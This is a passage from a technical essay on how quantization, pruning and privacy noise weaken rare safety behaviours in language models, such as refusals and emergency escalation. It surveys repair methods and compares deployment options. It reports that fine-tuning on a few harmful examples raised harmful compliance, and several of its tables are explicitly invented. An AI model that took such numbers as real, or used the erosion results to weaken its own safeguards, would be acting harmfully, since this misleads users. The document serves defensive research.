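2. Build a training set with 10 examples of three of the rules, 100 of another three, 1,000 of another three and 10,000 of the last three.
3. Build three more sets in which the counts rotate, so that every rule has each count once.
4. Train on each set with five seeds, for a total of 20 original models.
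5. Apply the constraint. For rounding or pruning, compress each original, ideally in several ways. For privacy noise, train 20 more models.
6. Test every model on 200 new prompts per rule, along with harmless near misses.

Rotating the counts tests each rule at every count, so one rule's difficulty can't be mistaken for an effect of rarity. It also keeps the total at 33,330 planted examples in every run. If some runs included more training than others, the effect of that extra training could be mistaken for an effect of the count. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues studied more than 1,500 quantized models and found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more text.

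For rounding and pruning, the researchers should also repeat the compression with two calibration sets, one with none of the planted triggers and one with equal numbers of each. A calibration set drawn from the training data would include far more of the common triggers, so it would protect the common rules for a reason unrelated to how well the model learned them.

The analysis then fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bL + cK + dLK,$$

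where p is the success rate, L is the base-10 logarithm of the training count, and K is 1 for a constrained model and 0 for an original. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The constraint's effect at a given count is c + dL, so d measures how much that effect changes when the count rises tenfold. This is the interaction between count and constraint. If the constraint does harm and d is positive, it harms rare behaviours more. The fit should also allow for differences between rules and between training runs.

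Privacy noise may need many more than five seeds, because its models don't share a training run with the originals as compressed copies do.

### Three possible results

Here are some invented success rates:

| Training count | Original | Constrained, with an interaction | Constrained, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 16% | 43% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 82% | 82% |
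| 10,000 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

In the last column, the constraint halves the odds of success at every count, so d is about zero. The rare behaviours are still the least reliable after the constraint, as they were before it. In the column with an interaction, the constraint divides the odds by 8 at a count of 10, by 4 at 100 and by 2 at 1,000, and leaves them unchanged at 10,000, so d is about 0.69.

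Rarity itself could cause the interaction, perhaps because a behaviour with few examples depends on a few easily damaged weights. Or the cause could be that rare behaviours have thin margins, in which case a common behaviour with equally thin margins would be just as fragile. To test between these explanations, the researchers can measure the margin of each test case in the original model, which is the log-probability of the right opening word minus that of the most likely alternative. The next table divides the cases that the original model got right into those with thin and wide margins. The numbers are again invented and are given per 100 test cases, on the assumption that the constraint corrects no wrong answers.

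| | 10 training examples | 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original right, thin margin | 55 | 10 |
| Original right, wide margin | 5 | 80 |
| Constrained model right | 16 | 82 |
| If rarity matters by itself: thin-margin cases kept | 27% | 91% |
| If rarity matters by itself: wide-margin cases kept | 27% | 91% |
| If rarity acts through margin: thin-margin cases kept | 20% | 20% |
| If rarity acts through margin: wide-margin cases kept | 100% | 100% |

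Both explanations produce exactly the same success rates, so an evaluator who recorded only success couldn't tell them apart. When rarity acts through margin, the rare behaviour does badly only because 55 of its 60 successes were precarious.

Adding the margin to the first formula wouldn't work, because an original model that always picks its most likely word succeeds exactly when the margin is positive. It is better to take only the cases that the original got right and predict whether the constrained model keeps them:

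$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a' + d'L + e\,m,$$

where q is the chance of keeping the case and m is its margin. If d′ stays clearly positive with the margin included, rarity matters in some way that the margin doesn't capture. If d′ falls to about zero while e is positive, rarity probably acts through margin.

"Probably" is needed because the experiment sets the number of examples but not the margins. Another property, such as dependence on a single layer, could make a behaviour both less certain and easier to damage. In a stronger test, the researchers would also set the margins. They could teach one rule from 10,000 examples, with a different opening word in a fraction of them, and adjust that fraction until the margins match those of a rule taught from 10 consistent examples. If both rules then lose the same share of cases, thin margins are enough to explain the loss.

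### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

A success rate can't rise above 100% or fall below zero, and both limits can distort the result. If the constraint halves every margin, a behaviour whose margins fall from 8 to 4 still succeeds every time, so it seems unaffected. *HiFA4* (2026) shows such hidden damage in a language model that did part of its calculations at 4 bits. Even on questions that every version answered correctly, simple 4-bit rounding had noticeably narrowed the margins. The 100% limit makes common behaviours look more robust than they are and can create a false interaction.

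At the other end, a rule that the original model follows only 2% of the time can't lose more than 2 points. If 10 examples are too few to teach a rule, the constraint will seem to do little harm to the rarest group. The pilot should therefore include both easy and subtle prompts, so that the original models score between about 20% and 95% for most example counts. It also helps to apply the constraint at several strengths and to analyse the change in margin as well as in success.

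Even away from these limits, the choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Take the constraint that halves the odds at every count:

| Training count | Absolute drop | Retention | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 points | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 13 points | 83% | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 91% | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 95% | 1.9 times |

Whether rare behaviours lose more than common ones depends on how the loss is measured. Rare behaviours lose more in percentage points and in retention, common behaviours lose more when the measure is growth in errors, and the odds of success fall by the same factor for both. The explanation that rarity acts through margin also depends on the scale. If a constraint lowers every margin by the same amount, rarity and the constraint do not interact when the outcome is the margin, but they may interact strongly when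 the outcome is success, because rare behaviours have more cases with margins near zero.

Some interactions remain on any scale. If the constraint harms the rare behaviour but leaves the common one unchanged, as in the invented case where the common behaviour stays at 95%, no change of scale can make the two effects equal. The same is true if the common behaviour improves while the rare one gets worse. Otherwise, the researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results. Log-odds are a reasonable choice for studying the cause, even if percentage points suit a release decision better.

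### Which parts researchers have carried out

Several studies have done parts of this experiment. Ramesh and colleagues planted facts different numbers of times and trained with and without privacy noise, and the 2019 digit experiments varied the number of 8s. Both controlled the count, but neither tested whether margins explained the result. Souly and colleagues varied how many examples of a triggered behaviour they planted, which shows that the method works in large language models, but they didn't then compress the models. Khalid and colleagues pruned classifiers with several seeds but didn't control how common each disease was, so the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise.

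The margin studies, *Sirius-Tiamat* and the one by Shewale and colleagues, measured margins before and after compression but didn't vary how many training examples each decision had. Singh and colleagues found that compressed models could no longer define some rare words. They suggest checking whether the lost definitions had thin margins, which they couldn't do because their software didn't record the probabilities of individual tokens.

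None of these studies varied the number of training examples of a refusal or an escalation, applied a constraint and measured the margins. A laboratory with its own safety-training data could do this on an unreleased research model. It could train the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of escalating each of several emergencies, rotate the counts between emergencies across training runs, and round the trained weights to 4 bits. The model would generalise from one emergency to another, so the number of examples would probably matter less than it would for the planted rules. Running both versions of the experiment would show how much protection this generalisation provides.

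## Preventing the loss and repairing it

If a behaviour is fragile because the model had too few examples of it, the obvious remedy is to write more. Examples of new situations probably help more than copies of existing examples, because a model can fit copies by memorising them.

When new examples are hard to get, the developer can give the existing ones more weight by multiplying their loss. Weighting by the inverse of class size would make one example from a class of 100 count a hundred times as much as one from a class of 10,000, so a single mislabelled conversation could do a lot of damage. A class-balanced loss is gentler. It multiplies each example's loss by

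$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n}},$$

where n is the size of the class and β is a number just below 1. With β = 0.999, the example from the small class counts about ten times as much.

### Logit adjustment

A classifier gives each option a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Logit adjustment subtracts a term for how common the option was in training:

$$\text{adjusted score}_y = f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

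where $f_y(x)$ is the raw score of option y, $\pi_y$ is its share of the training data, and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, it removes the effect of class frequency and keeps the evidence in the input.

Suppose 1% of a classifier's training conversations were emergencies, and it gives a conversation about a sore jaw a 5% chance of being one. Dividing each probability by its class's share of the training data gives 0.05/0.01 = 5 for an emergency and 0.95/0.99 = 0.96 for an ordinary conversation, so the classifier now flags the conversation. It also flags any other conversation with more than a 1% chance of being an emergency. If emergencies are as common in real traffic as in training, a 1% threshold is right only when missing an emergency is about 99 times as bad as a false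 alarm.

The developer can also build the correction into the training loss, as *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes for species with between 5 and 6,472 photographs each. The classifier then has to raise an emergency's score relative to an ordinary conversation's by about 4.6 (the logarithm of 99) more than it otherwise would. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) therefore classes the method partly as a way of widening margins. Wider margins should help a behaviour survive rounding, though a developer would have to round the model to confirm this.

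Logit adjustment can't make up for a narrow set of examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the method assumes each class looks the same in training and in use, which is doubtful when a class has few examples. If every emergency in the training data involved crushing chest pain, correcting for class frequency won't teach the classifier to recognise an emergency where the symptom is a sore jaw.

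It is also possible to correct too much. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared two corrections on a collection of small pictures in which the largest class had 100 times as many examples as the smallest:

| Correction | Frequent classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling every class equally | 64.3% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
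| Both | 48.7% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Using both gained 5 points on the rare classes over logit adjustment alone, but lost nearly 14 on the frequent ones.

A chatbot writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list, so logit adjustment suits a separate emergency classifier better than it suits the chatbot itself.

### Choosing which safety examples to add

For chatbots, the choice of safety examples matters most when the developer can add only a few. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a few safety examples. They compared random safety examples with refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of harm. A scoring model rated the replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

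| Safety examples added | 0 | 50 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.37 | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Refusals spread over categories | 2.37 | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Choosing the examples carefully helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference at 1,000. Over-refusal also rose with the number of examples, so a developer should probably include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as well.

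The main model was apparently the version of Llama 2 without safety training. If so, these results are better evidence about teaching refusals than about preserving them. A Llama 3 model that already had safety training also did better with 100 evenly spread refusals than with 100 random examples (0.70 against 0.83, where lower is better).

For escalation, the equivalent would be to include as many examples of diabetic ketoacidosis as of chest pain. The scores above are averages over all kinds of harm, so they don't show whether the less common kinds gained more.

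### Upweighting under privacy noise

Upweighting conflicts with DP-SGD's limit C on how much one example can change the sum of gradients. If the developer multiplies an example's loss by 10 before clipping, clipping removes most or all of the increase. If the developer multiplies the clipped gradient by 10 instead, that example can change the sum by up to 10C, and keeping the same ε requires ten times as much noise. Repeating the example ten times causes much the same problem.

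Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, measured this on the handwritten digits with only 500 images of the 8, at ε = 6.55. They also tested group-wise clipping, which gives each group k its own threshold:

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ with gradients longer than } C_0}{\text{share of the whole batch with gradients longer than } C_0}\right).$$

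If 90% of the 8s and 45% of the batch exceed C₀ = 1, the threshold for 8s is 3. The software adds noise to its estimates of these shares to keep them private, and scales the gradient noise to the largest threshold. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost compared with training without privacy.

| Method | 8s | 2s | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 68 | 7 | 11 |
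| Upweighting rare digits, with noise to match | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Group-wise clipping, C₀ = 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Upweighting made the losses equal, partly by doubling the loss on the 2s. Group-wise clipping did far better, but much of its gain may come simply from higher thresholds. Raising the clipping threshold C to 3 for every digit cut the loss on the 8s from 68 points to 20.

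Group-wise clipping requires the developer to label every training example with its group, so it can't protect a behaviour that nobody listed. It also makes privacy unequal. Everyone gets at least the stated guarantee, but the common groups get a stronger one because their gradients are shorter and the noise is the same.

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for labels. Its method starts from adaptive clipping, which adjusts the clipping threshold C during training to follow the typical gradient length. Once the model has learned the common examples, their gradients shrink and C shrinks with them, so the rare examples lose most of their influence. In a toy problem, the task is to estimate the average of a set of points, 60% of which are at 0 and 40% at 1. As C shrinks, every point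 ends up with the same tiny influence, so the estimate settles at the majority's value of 0 instead of the true average of 0.4.

Their remedy is a floor on C. With about 600 images of the digit 8 and ε = 2, a small network's accuracy on its worst digit was 78% with the floor, 71% with adaptive clipping but no floor, and 68% with a constant C. Average accuracy across the digits also rose. On two sets of census records, however, the gain over a constant C wasn't statistically significant. The floor is one more setting to tune, and tuning on private data uses some of the privacy budget. A fixed floor of 0.1 avoids this tuning, and accuracy on the worst digit was still 75%.

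Neither study trained a language model, so it is unclear how much either method would help a chatbot.

### Teaching the behaviour outside the private phase

The developer can often avoid this conflict by having clinicians write the examples that teach escalation instead of taking them from customers. Training on the clinicians' examples needs no clipping or noise.

This training can come before or after the private fine-tuning. Because of a property of differential privacy called post-processing, nothing anyone does to the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. A final round of ordinary safety training therefore uses none of the privacy budget. It may erase some of what the model learned from the private data, so the developer should test for that as well.

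This seems the best remedy for most rare safety behaviours under privacy noise, but it fails when the important cases exist only in private data, such as the unusual ways a hospital's patients describe their symptoms.

### Protecting the behaviour during compression

The simplest protection is to add emergencies to the calibration text. In the earlier pruning example, 9 of the 128 passages (about 7%) had to be emergencies to save the weight that mattered.

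The developer needs to check the replies in those passages too, because some compression methods also train on them. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one such method, AQLM, to compress a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before compression, 18.5% after compression with ordinary conversations, and 77.4% after compression with ten harmful requests and harmful answers. Most of that last figure probably comes from the training rather than the rounding, since the original model complied with 50% after training on the same ten examples.

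Another option is to keep the most important weights at higher precision. Chen and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on a set of prompts, then kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. Under an attack that varies the sampling settings, the original Llama 2 complied with 29.8% of harmful requests at a temperature of 0.95. An ordinary 4-bit copy complied with 37.1%, and the mixed-precision copy with 30.6%.

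Keeping some weights at 16 bits takes more memory. If a share s of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest are stored at 4, the average is 4 + 12s bits per weight. The paper's default share is 60%, and if the researchers used it here, the model averaged 11.2 bits, more than an 8-bit copy. A developer should also calculate the scores separately for each rare behaviour, because a weight that matters only for diabetic emergencies would rank low in an average over all safety prompts.

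Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change what the compression method tries to preserve. Most methods only try to keep the outputs close to the original's. Theirs also pushes them away from the base model, the version from before the model learned to follow instructions and refuse:

$$L = D_{\text{top}}(p_{\text{original}}, p_{\text{compressed}}) - \alpha\, D_{\text{diff}}(p_{\text{base}}, p_{\text{compressed}}).$$

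Here D measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the original model gives the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the original and the base model. If the original begins a reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and the base model does so 5% of the time, "Sorry" falls in the second group, and the loss penalises a drift in its probability back towards 5%.

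The researchers stored both weights and activations at 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

| Model | Original | Best other 4-bit method | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The method added about four minutes to a 22-minute compression and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The gain on Llama 3.1 fell from 2.6 points with α = 0.75 to 0.6 with α = 0.5. The developer also needs the base model, which outsiders can't always get.

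The method preserved safety without any safety prompts, using 128 passages from Wikipedia as calibration text. Adding emergency conversations to them might protect escalation better.

### Repairing a compressed model

Q-resafe can also repair a model after compression:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the compressed model.
2. Mark the original's reply as the better one in each pair.
3. Train the compressed model to prefer the better replies, changing only the weights with the highest safety scores.
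4. Round the changes back to 4 bits.

Chen and colleagues used ordinary conversations as prompts and varied the share of weights that training could change. The model was again Llama 2.

| Share of weights | Harmful requests answered | GPU hours | Quality of replies (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
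| All | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Selecting weights saved time but didn't make the model safer. In another comparison, ordinary preference training without the selection also worked about as well (1.5% against 1.6%) but took 9.6 GPU hours instead of 1.2. The repaired model took up 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for the smallest 4-bit versions and 12.6 GB for the original.

It is less clear that the method repaired damage from rounding. The starting figure of 42.2% matches the paper's result for QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model while compressing it. QLoRA's figure was almost the same at 8 bits (41.7%), so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage.

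In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use the rounding step to try to repair damage from fine-tuning. For each layer of the original chat model, they find a boundary that separates the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. They then choose the rounding settings for the fine-tuned model so that the activations for harmful requests move back to the correct side of the boundary while those for harmless requests stay where they are. This takes 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples.

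A Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful gave harmful replies to 44.2% of harmful requests. Q-realign cut this to 8.7% with the model compressed to 8 bits, while the best of four other defences, none of which compressed the model, cut it to 15.0%. With weights at 4 bits, Q-realign's figure was 13.6%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.3% to about 45%. Repairing a model of this size took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

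When both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but accuracy collapsed to 28.4%. The researchers call the low harm score meaningless because the model had become incoherent.

### Rare emergencies and over-refusal

The main repair results for both methods come from AdvBench, a collection of 520 openly harmful instructions. Wee and colleagues mainly used SafetyBench and also tested one model on AdvBench. None of these tests sorted prompts by how rare they were in training, and none included escalation.

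The three papers' main results also omit any test of over-refusal. A repair that made a model refuse every alarming-sounding request would score just as well on AdvBench as one that restored its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Q-realign may be especially prone to over-refusal, because 50 harmless examples can't cover many harmless requests that sound harmful.

A developer could adapt Q-resafe to escalation by using prompts that describe several hundred emergencies and an equal number of near misses. They would need to remove the pairs in which the original model fails, because otherwise the training would prefer a reply that misses a heart attack whenever the original model missed it. Q-realign would need a new boundary, because a user asking what to take for a sore jaw isn't making a harmful request.

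### A separate detector

The developer can also have a small, separate classifier screen each conversation and pass any that look like emergencies to the original model or to a person, so that the compressed model doesn't have to handle them. Compressing the model can't damage the classifier, and the developer can change its threshold without retraining anything.

Passing flagged conversations to the original model also means that false alarms do little harm. If the detector flags a novelist's question about heart attacks, the original model can answer it. A fixed message telling the user to call an ambulance would annoy the novelist and might lead other users to ignore the warning.

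The detector will also miss some emergencies, and they are likely to be the same ones that the compressed model misses. Both will detect an emergency more easily from crushing chest pain than from a sore jaw. Multiplying their miss rates assumes that they fail independently, so it underestimates how often both miss the same emergency. A detector also can't ask the question that would have revealed the emergency, and it has to read whole conversations to catch a danger that emerges slowly.

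### Choosing between 8 bits, a repair and a detector

The table uses the earlier service, which has 10 million conversations and 1,000 medical emergencies a week. The original model misses 50 of those emergencies. As before, a miss counts as 100 units of harm and a needless escalation as 1, and the limit on extra harm is 1,000 units a week. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Option | Misses | Extra needless escalations | Extra harm | Running cost |
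|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | – | – | $120,000 |
| 8-bit | 52 | 100 | 300 | $70,000 |
| 4-bit | 120 | 0 | 7,000 | $40,000 |
| 4-bit with repair | 55 | 3,000 | 3,500 | $40,000 |
| 4-bit with detector | 82 | 0 | 3,200 | $43,000 |
| 4-bit with more sensitive detector | 56 | 0 | 600 | $44,000 |

The repair brings misses almost back to the original level but fails because it adds 3,000 needless escalations. These are only 3 in every 10,000 conversations, and a test without near misses would never show them. If including near misses in the repair data cut the added escalations to 300, the extra harm would fall to 800 units and the repair would pass.

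The first detector catches 900 of the 1,000 emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. The original model escalates 873 of the 900. The other 100 are mostly subtle cases, and the 4-bit model escalates only 45 of them, so the total is 82 misses. If the developer had assumed that the 4-bit model would do as well on those 100 as on emergencies in general (88%), the estimate would have been 39 misses, and using the detector with both models would have seemed safer than using the original model alone.

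Lowering the threshold so the detector catches 980 emergencies raises false alarms to 1% of conversations. The original model then also handles about 100,000 conversations that aren't emergencies, but this adds only about $1,000 a week, and the option passes.

The remaining options are to use the 8-bit model or to add the more sensitive detector to the 4-bit model. The detector saves $26,000 a week but protects only the chatbot's response to medical emergencies. Suicidal crises and hazardous requests would each need a separate detector or repair, and behaviours that nobody listed would have no protection. The 8-bit model is therefore the better choice here, provided it also passes the tests for the other behaviours. If the chatbot has to run on a phone with too little memory for 8 bits and no reliable connection to the original model, the developer should choose the 4-bit model with a repair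 that includes near misses, and release it only if it passes the same tests.
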